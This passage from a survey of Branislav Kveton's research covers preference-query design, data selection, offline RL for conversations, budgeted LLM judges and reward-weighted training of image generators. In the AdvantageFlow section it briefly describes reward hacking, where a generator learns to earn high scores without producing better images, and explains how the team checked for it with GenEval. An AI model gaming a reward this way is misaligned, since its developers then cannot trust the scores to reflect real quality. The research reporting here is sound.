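The team also bounded the ranking loss, the number of pairs of answers in the wrong order. For two answers whose rewards differ by Δ, the probability of a wrong order is at most 2 exp(−Δ²n/(8d)). With d = 36 features and Δ = 0.5, reducing this bound to 1% takes about n = 6,100 queries, far more than the experiments needed to show a benefit. The prediction-error bound for rankings has an extra factor of K⁶, where K is the number of answers ranked at once, so it gets worse for longer rankings even though they contain more information. Mukherjee and colleagues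 note that the result they built on may be loose in K.

They compared Dope with random choice, two simpler ways of picking varied questions, and APO, an earlier method that greedily selects pairs of answers. The table shows how many queries Dope needed to match the lowest ranking loss its closest competitors reached.

| Test with ranking feedback | Questions | Answers per question | Queries, closest competitors | Queries, Dope |
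|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 400 | 4 | 100 | 60 |
| Nectar | 2,000 | 5 | 500 | 150 |
| Anthropic | 2,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 300 |

Nectar and the Anthropic dataset contain real questions and answers, but the team simulated the feedback in these tests by fitting a Plackett–Luce model to the preferences in each dataset and drawing new rankings from it. The savings therefore show how much a good design helps when the preference model is correct. The team left training reward models for actual language models to future work, and did not prove that Dope is close to the best possible method.

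### Ranking a hundred answers a few at a time

In Dope, each question comes with a list short enough for a person to rank. But a search engine may have 100 results for one query, of which a person can rank perhaps ten. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose those ten. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to compute a design without listing all the subsets.

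They started from the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard way to solve such problems. It begins with some distribution of queries over the subsets. In each step, it finds the subset whose share, if increased slightly, would raise the logarithm of the determinant fastest, and moves some probability to it. Each step adds at most one new subset, so the final design contains few subsets. The difficulty is finding that subset among 17 trillion in every step.

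At each step, their algorithm, DopeWolfe, scores a random sample of subsets, at most 100,000 in the largest tests, and picks the best one. Scoring the sample takes little computation because a subset's score is the sum of its pairs' scores. There are only 4,950 pairs among 100 answers, so the algorithm scores every pair once per step and then adds up the scores for each subset. It also updates the inverse of V after each step instead of recomputing it.

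The method converged much faster in practice than its proof guarantees. The bound on the number of steps grows with the number of subsets divided by the sample size, a ratio of about 170 million in the largest case. The proof assumes that a step makes no progress if its sample misses the best subset, but the team did not see such a slowdown. For a problem with 161,700 subsets, 1,000 steps took 27 minutes, and about 100 steps were usually enough.

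With simulated feedback, DopeWolfe had a lower ranking loss on all three datasets than random choice and two clustering methods, though one of the clustering methods needed too much memory to run on Nectar. The team reported that DopeWolfe reduced the number of queries needed on Nectar by an order of magnitude. They also tested it with real rankings of 100 answers from two search datasets, where it again did better than random choice for every K they tried. Both methods improved as K grew.

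The real rankings are a better test of the approach because no Plackett–Luce model generated them, but the conditions were still favorable. The team used only one question from each dataset, the rankings had no noise, and the embeddings were longer, chosen so that a linear model could plausibly reproduce the true order. Thekumparampil and colleagues list further limits: they studied only one model of feedback, their error bound grows with d² where d should be possible, and they had not yet tried the larger embeddings that aligning a language model would require.

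### Choosing training examples and reusing old comparisons

The same calculation can select data for fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In *FisherSFT*, Deb, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2025) looked for the n most informative sentences in a larger collection. Rohan Deb did the work as an intern at Amazon, and Kveton was at Adobe by the time it appeared.

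The last layer of a language model turns an embedding of the text so far into a probability for every next token (a word or piece of a word). The formula is much like the one for the top choice in the Plackett–Luce model. If the embeddings are treated as fixed, θ has one weight for every combination of embedding entry and token. With embeddings of about 1,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the information matrix would have 100 million rows. Deb and colleagues used a lower bound, as in the ranking problem, to shrink it to about 1,000 rows.

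Their algorithm adds one sentence at a time, always choosing the one that most increases the logarithm of the determinant. This increase, the sentence's gain, can only shrink as the set grows, because the sentences already chosen may provide some of the same information. The algorithm therefore doesn't need to recompute a sentence's gain if its last computed value is below the best gain found so far.

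On synthetic data, 1,000 sentences chosen this way gave as low a worst-case prediction error as 2,000 chosen by the best competing method. In a small test on real text, the team fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on selections from 10,000 sentences of Shakespeare, and had the larger model GPT-4o judge which of two continuations was more fluent Shakespeare. GPT-4o chose FisherSFT's text in 52% to 84% of cases, depending on the competing method and the number of sentences. With 100 prompts per comparison, 52% is no evidence of a difference, but all 18 results were above 50%.

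FisherSFT's criterion favors sentences with varied embeddings but does not measure their quality, so it probably works best on a collection that has already been cleaned. *What Should SFT Learn* (2026) also uses information gain, but to weight the tokens within a fixed set of examples.

Another way to reduce annotation is to reuse comparisons people have already made. In a project done outside Amazon, *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) used rankings of one language model's answers to estimate how well another model would do. They measured a model by how often the answer it puts first in a list of K is the one people prefer.

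One approach is to fit a Plackett–Luce model to the old rankings and use it to predict how people would judge the new model's lists. The estimate can be badly off if the fitted model is wrong. Another approach, reweighting the old data, avoids this risk. If the new model would produce a list with probability 0.3 and the old one produced it with probability 0.1, that list counts three times. But when the old and new models differ a lot, a few lists with huge weights can dominate the result.

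Bhargava and colleagues reduced this problem by observing that, under the Plackett–Luce model, people's preferences depend on which answers are in the list but not on their order. The researchers could therefore calculate the weights by comparing the probabilities of sets instead of ordered lists. For example, if every list contains all seven possible answers, the answers can appear in 5,040 orders but form only one set, so all the weights equal 1. The team also combined the two approaches by using reweighted data to correct the fitted model's predictions. The combined estimate is right on average if either the fitted model or the probabilities are correct.

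When the team added noise to the features, the fitted model alone became less accurate than reweighting, while the combined estimates lost less accuracy. They then used 500 Nectar prompts, with the language model Phi-3 as the old system and mixtures of Phi-3 and Llama 3 as the new ones. For lists of more than two answers, reweighting by sets was the most accurate. For pairs, the fitted model did well, mainly because people were close to evenly split on most of them, so always guessing 0.5 was nearly right. In all these tests, the models only chose among seven given answers. The reweighting methods need probabilities over all the candidates, and a language model that writes freely has too many possible answers to list.

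### When the preference model is wrong

The designs are only as good as the embeddings. If a correct answer and a subtly wrong one have almost the same embedding, the difference between their feature vectors is close to zero. A linear model can then hardly distinguish them, and the design gives the comparison almost no value, even though a person's judgment might be most useful there. The tests of Dope made this more likely by compressing embeddings of 768 numbers to ten or six. They could not reveal the problem because the simulated preferences depended on the same compressed features.

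The methods also use a single θ for all annotators. Suppose a third of them rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison would give all three answers the same reward and predict an even split on every pair. More comparisons, however well chosen, would make the estimates more precise but leave the prediction wrong.

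Researchers elsewhere have applied optimal design to harder problems while keeping both assumptions. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) point out that earlier design methods, including Dope, usually work only with a finite set of options. They study a learner that acts over many steps, as a robot does, and a person who compares two of its trajectories, the full sequences of states and actions. The learner cannot choose trajectories freely for comparison because it must first find a way to produce them.

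Their method draws reward weights at random around the current estimate, similarly to Thompson sampling, and trains a policy for those weights. A version that needs fewer queries gathers a batch of trajectory pairs and uses a greedy optimal design to choose which ones to show people, who can then answer in parallel. In their experiments, it was competitive with learning from the true reward while asking relatively few questions. The method still assumes that rewards are linear in fixed features and that one Bradley–Terry model describes everyone who answers.

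## 2024–2026: Training and judging generative models at Adobe, and public views on AI

Kveton's Amazon papers dealt mainly with which human judgments to collect. At Adobe he has also worked on training language models and image generators on judgments. Most of the judgments in this newer work come from other models, which score answers or pictures in place of a person. These judgments are cheap, but the results depend on how good the scores are.

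### Learning from scored conversations

People often leave out details when they ask an assistant for help. The assistant can guess or ask a clarifying question, and only the final answer shows whether the question was worth asking. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) trained language models for such conversations in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*. All nine authors worked at Adobe Research, and Subhojyoti Mukherjee had also been the first author of the Dope paper.

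They used offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from recorded interactions instead of new ones. An existing model first holds a batch of conversations, and each conversation τ receives a single reward r(τ), such as a score for the final answer. The aim is a new model whose own conversations would earn a high average reward,

V(θ) = E_new[ r(τ) ].

But the recorded conversations come from the old model. An exact correction would multiply each reward by u, the conversation's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. A few huge values of u can dominate the result, a problem Kveton also met in his work on logged human feedback, which used the same kind of reweighting. PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods for language models, use a ratio like this for each token and clip it to limit its effect.

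Mukherjee and colleagues got rid of the ratios. They maximize

J(θ) = E_old[ r(τ) Σₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ; θ) ],

where aₜ is the assistant's message at step t, hₜ is the task and the conversation up to that point, and π is the probability that the new model would write that message. If every reward were 1, this would be ordinary fine-tuning, which makes the recorded messages more probable. With rewards, good conversations count for more.

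The justification is the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u. Replacing u with 1 + log u in the exact correction gives J plus a constant, which never exceeds V if no reward is negative. The two are equal when the new model is the same as the old one, so any model with a higher J than the old one must also have a higher V. The bound gets looser as the models move apart. If a conversation is ten times as likely under the new model, the bound multiplies its reward by only about 3.3 instead of 10.

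The algorithm, Refit, needs only a small change to standard fine-tuning software. Developers can also use it on a closed model that accepts only training examples, by repeating each example according to its reward. An example with a reward of 2.3 would appear twice with probability 0.7 and three times with probability 0.3.

A variant called Swift weights each conversation by its reward minus the mean reward of conversations on the same task, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. This helps when rewards are similar, such as all between 9 and 10, because Refit then gives bad conversations nearly as much weight as good ones. For three conversations with rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, Refit uses the rewards themselves as weights, while Swift's weights are about 0.91, 0.16 and −1.07. The negative weight pushes the model away from the worst conversation, but it also breaks the lower-bound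 argument, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

Earlier methods use less of the information in the rewards. STaR-GATE fine-tunes only on the conversations with the highest rewards, so it might discard a conversation with a reward of 0.6 along with one with a reward of 0.1. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, making the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. A pair with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 counts the same as a pair with 0.51 and 0.49. StepDPO builds such pairs for every step of a conversation.

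The team tested these methods on six datasets of questions about science, general knowledge, math and databases. The assistant was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. In one set of tests, a scripted teacher asked it to solve a problem, then to think harder, then to give a final answer. In the other set, the assistant could also ask clarifying questions, and a teacher that combined a script with the same Llama model answered them.

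An earlier version of the paper reports 12 comparisons with the scripted teacher. The reward was an overall score from 0 to 10 that GPT-4o gave each conversation. Swift had the highest accuracy in seven comparisons and was in the top two in ten. The table shows two of these comparisons, on science exam questions (ARC) and database queries (CoSQL), both with instructions to reason before answering. STaR-GATE-D is a variant of STaR-GATE with an extra distillation step.

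| Method | ARC accuracy | ARC score | CoSQL accuracy | CoSQL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | 80% | 7.19 | 65% | 4.87 |
| Refit | 79% | 7.12 | 65% | 4.91 |
| STaR-GATE | 70% | 6.67 | 62% | 5.28 |
| STaR-GATE-D | 76% | 5.47 | 49% | 3.94 |
| DPO | 65% | 5.72 | 52% | 4.34 |
| StepDPO | 64% | 5.46 | 53% | 4.37 |
| Untrained model | 38% | 6.47 | 20% | 5.65 |

Swift's lead in accuracy over the better version of STaR-GATE is within the noise on both datasets, but its lead over the two preference-based methods, DPO and StepDPO, is much larger. StepDPO is the fairer comparison because the DPO baseline learned to answer without any conversation.

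The scores are harder to interpret. On CoSQL, the untrained model had the lowest accuracy but the highest score, so training with Swift lowered the score it was meant to raise. The automatic accuracy check may have rejected some right answers because of their format. On ARC, GPT-4o rated the correctness of the untrained model's answers at 7.3 out of 10 and Swift's at 8.1, a far smaller gap than between their accuracies of 38% and 80%. GPT-4o may also have given high scores to fluent but wrong answers.

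### How often to ask a judge

LLM-as-a-judge means using a large language model to score a model's answers. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026), Aadirupa Saha and Aniket Wagde of the University of Illinois Chicago, writing with Kveton, put the price of one such judgment at a cent or less, compared with $5 for a person's. A judge can score the same answer differently each time, so developers often ask several times and average the scores. They usually ask the same number of times about every answer, which wastes queries on answers whose scores hardly vary.

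The standard error of an average of n scores with variance σ² is √(σ²/n). If two answers have score variances of 4 and 1, splitting 100 queries evenly between them gives standard errors of 0.28 and 0.14, respectively. Using 80 queries on the first answer and 20 on the second gives 0.22 for both. An even split would need 160 queries to reduce the larger error to 0.22.

If the variances are known, the algorithm, Robin, sends each query to the answer with the largest σ²/n, its variance divided by the number of queries it has already received. Each answer therefore gets queries in proportion to its variance. With B queries in total, the worst error is at most of order √(Σσᵢ²/B), up to a logarithmic factor.

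In practice nobody knows the variances in advance. A second algorithm, Robin-Hood, first queries every answer equally often and then applies the same rule with an upper confidence bound on each variance. It tries to measure all the answers accurately, while most of Kveton's bandit algorithms look for the best option. An answer with variable scores therefore gets more queries even if it is clearly bad.

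The team tested both algorithms on 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They collected 30 scores per answer and quality from each of two small models, and simulated further queries by drawing from those scores. For helpfulness with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, Robin-Hood's worst error after 50,000 queries was 0.265. Splitting the queries evenly gave an error of 0.413 after 50,000 queries and 0.291 after 100,000.

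Saha and colleagues conclude that their method, Robin-Hood, roughly halves the number of queries needed. In four of the eight combinations of judge and quality, its error at 50,000 queries was no higher than the even split's at 100,000. In the other four, it was 6% to 22% higher, though still well below the even split's error at 50,000.

These savings require a large query budget. The warm-up took about 20 queries per answer, so a developer who can make only five per answer gains nothing. With a warm-up of about 11, the error leveled off, and by 50,000 queries it was about the same as with an even split. The likely cause is that Robin-Hood computes its confidence bound by multiplying the observed variance by a factor. If an answer's first few scores are identical, the observed variance is zero and the algorithm stops querying that answer. Plain bootstrapping got stuck on unlucky histories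 in much the same way. The theoretical guarantee does not cover these experiments, because it requires a warm-up of about 385 queries per answer, which adds up to more than seven times the total budget of 50,000.

Repeated queries reduce noise but not a judge's bias. The analysis assumes that scores vary around the true score, but if a judge overrates long answers by half a point, the average of 1,000 scores will still be about half a point too high. Averaging may also not remove mistakes like one in the paper's sample judgment, where the judge calls an answer "accurate and up-to-date" even though it describes giving ChatGPT information in a chat as "training" the model. The chat itself does not retrain the model. The averaged scores did correlate better with human ratings as the query budget grew, so reducing noise is useful, but the improvement does not show how much bias remains.

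*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) extended the problem to several judges with different prices. The team, which thanks Kveton for comments, proved that it is best to spend each answer's whole share of the budget on the judge with the lowest product of price and variance. For 12 units of money, a judge with price 3 and variance 1 gives an average with variance 1/4, which is better than the 1/3 from a judge with price 1 and variance 4. The team also adds a constant to every estimated standard deviation, so an answer whose first scores agree still gets more queries.

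Lee and colleagues also assume that the judges are unbiased. Without that assumption, their criterion could favor a useless judge, since one that gave every answer the same score would have zero variance. In their tests on HelpSteer2, the errors appeared to level off above zero. The researchers suggest that the judges' average scores may have differed from the consensus scores used as the truth.

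### Training image generators by reward

Image generators can learn from scores much as conversational models do. In *AdvantageFlow*, Kveton, Rao and colleagues (2026) worked with flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models. During training, a flow model receives a clean image x₀ mixed with random noise and predicts the clean image. The usual loss is the squared error ‖f − x₀‖², where f is the prediction.

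An earlier method, Flow-GRPO, treats the noise-removal steps that produce an image as a sequence of decisions. It has to add randomness to otherwise deterministic steps and learn which steps contributed to the final image's reward. AdvantageFlow avoids both problems by returning to the original training loss. For each prompt, a slowly updated copy of the model generates several images, and a reward model scores them. Each image gets an advantage A, which is its reward minus the average for that prompt, scaled and limited to the range from −1 to 1. The model then trains on these images, weighted by their advantages.

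Negative weights make this unstable. For an image with A = −0.5, the loss is −0.5‖f − x₀‖², which falls without limit as the prediction moves away from the image. Kveton and colleagues therefore add two penalties:

A‖f − x₀‖² + γ‖f − f_old‖² + λ‖f − f_ref‖².

Here f_old is the slowly updated copy's prediction, and f_ref is the original model's. The second penalty helps preserve abilities that the reward does not measure. For any image, the loss has a single lowest point if A + γ + λ is positive. Since A is never below −1, any γ above 1 is enough.

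For example, suppose a single pixel has the value 1 in the generated image, f_old is 0, γ is 1.1 and λ is negligible. If the image is bad, with A = −0.5, the loss is lowest at f = A/(A + γ) = −0.83, so the prediction still moves away from the bad image, but only a limited distance. If the image is good, with A = 0.5, the loss is lowest at f = 0.31. A variant that sets γ to 1 − A makes the two shifts equal in size, moving the minimums to −0.5 and 0.5.

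The first penalty can also be derived by training toward a distribution in which each image's probability rises or falls in proportion to its advantage. In the part of the resulting loss that does not depend on the rewards, the older copy's prediction can replace the individual images, which are noisier. The derivation assumes that this prediction is exactly the average clean image for a given noisy mixture. In practice the prediction only approximates that average, and the team presents the theory as a justification of the loss rather than an exact account of training.

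The experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and compared AdvantageFlow with Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT, the strongest earlier method based on the original training loss. DiffusionNFT's loss is closely related to the γ = 1 − A variant. On two reward models that predict which images people prefer, this variant reached DiffusionNFT's best reward in half the training time, and a fixed γ of 1.1 did slightly better. On a test of rendering text in images, the variant achieved twice DiffusionNFT's reward, but this lead disappeared when the team switched to DiffusionNFT's original setting for the test.

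Most runs took up to 35 GPU hours and used four images per prompt, a sixth as many as in the original DiffusionNFT experiments. In a run of 125 GPU hours with 16 images per prompt, both variants reached DiffusionNFT's best reward in less than a third of the training time.

A generator can also learn to earn high scores without making better pictures, which is called reward hacking. To check for this, the team used GenEval to test models trained on the sum of three learned rewards. GenEval uses fixed rules to check whether a picture has the right objects, numbers, colors and positions. The table gives the overall scores, out of 1. Guidance is an optional technique that strengthens the prompt's influence during generation.

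| Model | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.268 | 0.617 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.638 | 0.702 |
| AdvantageFlow, γ = 1 − A | 0.671 | 0.743 |
| AdvantageFlow, γ = 1.1 | 0.700 | 0.749 |

Without guidance, the version with γ = 1.1 scored 0.737 on counting, compared with 0.609 for DiffusionNFT. With guidance, DiffusionNFT scored higher on position, 0.325 compared with 0.290. GenEval is useful evidence because the models did not train on it, but it measures only composition. Kveton and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one image model and did not investigate the quality of the reward models.

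Liao, Xu and colleagues, an outside group at NVIDIA and the University of Texas at Austin, built on this work in *SIFR* (November 2026). They showed that AdvantageFlow, DiffusionNFT and four other methods fit one formula, a weighted loss plus penalties for moving away from a reference model. Their own method limits that movement and adjusts the strength of the penalty during training to stay within the limit. Users of AdvantageFlow must choose γ and λ themselves, and Kveton and colleagues say a more complete theory for choosing them is needed.

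When Liao's team replaced the negative weights with zeros, training collapsed, which supports AdvantageFlow's use of negative weights. The adjustable penalty also outperformed five fixed strengths, but these ranged from 0.01 to 0.5, well below AdvantageFlow's 1.1, and applied to a somewhat different loss. SIFR outperformed DiffusionNFT on most tests, as AdvantageFlow had, but the main experiments do not include AdvantageFlow, so it remains unknown which of the two newer methods is better. SIFR scored 0.978 on GenEval with the same image model, but it was trained on GenEval's own reward, so that score is not comparable with AdvantageFlow's 0.749.

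### The 2025 interview

In Adobe Research's interview *Our evolving relationship with artificial intelligence* (August 2025), Kveton described clicks as a very limited form of interaction and said that conversations with generative models are much richer. He was especially interested in using language models to simulate people. He said user studies are slow and that simulated users could replace or supplement some of them. For example, one model could play a sales assistant who knows a store's products, and another could play a customer. The assistant could then improve through reinforcement learning on their conversations.

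The conversation paper tests a simple version of this idea, with a partly scripted teacher and quiz questions instead of customers. It shows that a model can learn from simulated conversations, but does not test whether simulated users behave like real ones. Kveton also lists a 2026 survey of user simulation, with 30 authors, and a 2025 benchmark for simulating personalized conversations.

He compared AI agents to functions in a program, which people can write separately and reuse. A model trained to predict the next word may be bad at solving systems of equations, so it makes sense for it to use an existing tool, which he was willing to call an agent. On this view, nobody needs to train one big model to do everything.

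The interview also covers Brand Concierge, which Adobe announced in March 2025. Companies use the product to set up conversational agents that help customers find products on their websites. Kveton collaborated on it and expected more websites to adopt such agents, because "no one wants to just click through links anymore." Adobe Research does not say which of his methods, if any, the product uses.

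Kveton said he had never expected to see such language models in his lifetime. Asked about the future of AI, he responded to worries about superhuman systems by noting that computers have beaten people at chess and checkers for decades. He said that being human also involves empathy, creativity and the ability to work in groups, and that he looked forward to computers helping people enhance these abilities. For him, the question was how to advance without people feeling threatened by technology.

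This is a personal outlook, and none of the three papers tests it. The comparison with chess does not address much of the worry, because a chess program does only one thing. Kveton did not discuss misuse, regulation or how to keep control of very capable systems. A brief search found no other talks or statements by him on AI safety or governance, though some may exist. The abstract of the paper on judges mentions implications for AI safety only in passing.

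### Service and mentoring

Kveton served as an area chair for UAI in 2025, fifteen years after he and Valko presented their face recognition work there. He has also been a mentor at KInIT, a Slovak research institute for intelligent technologies, where he co-supervised Matej Čief. He was on the committee for Valko's habilitation, a qualification beyond the doctorate.
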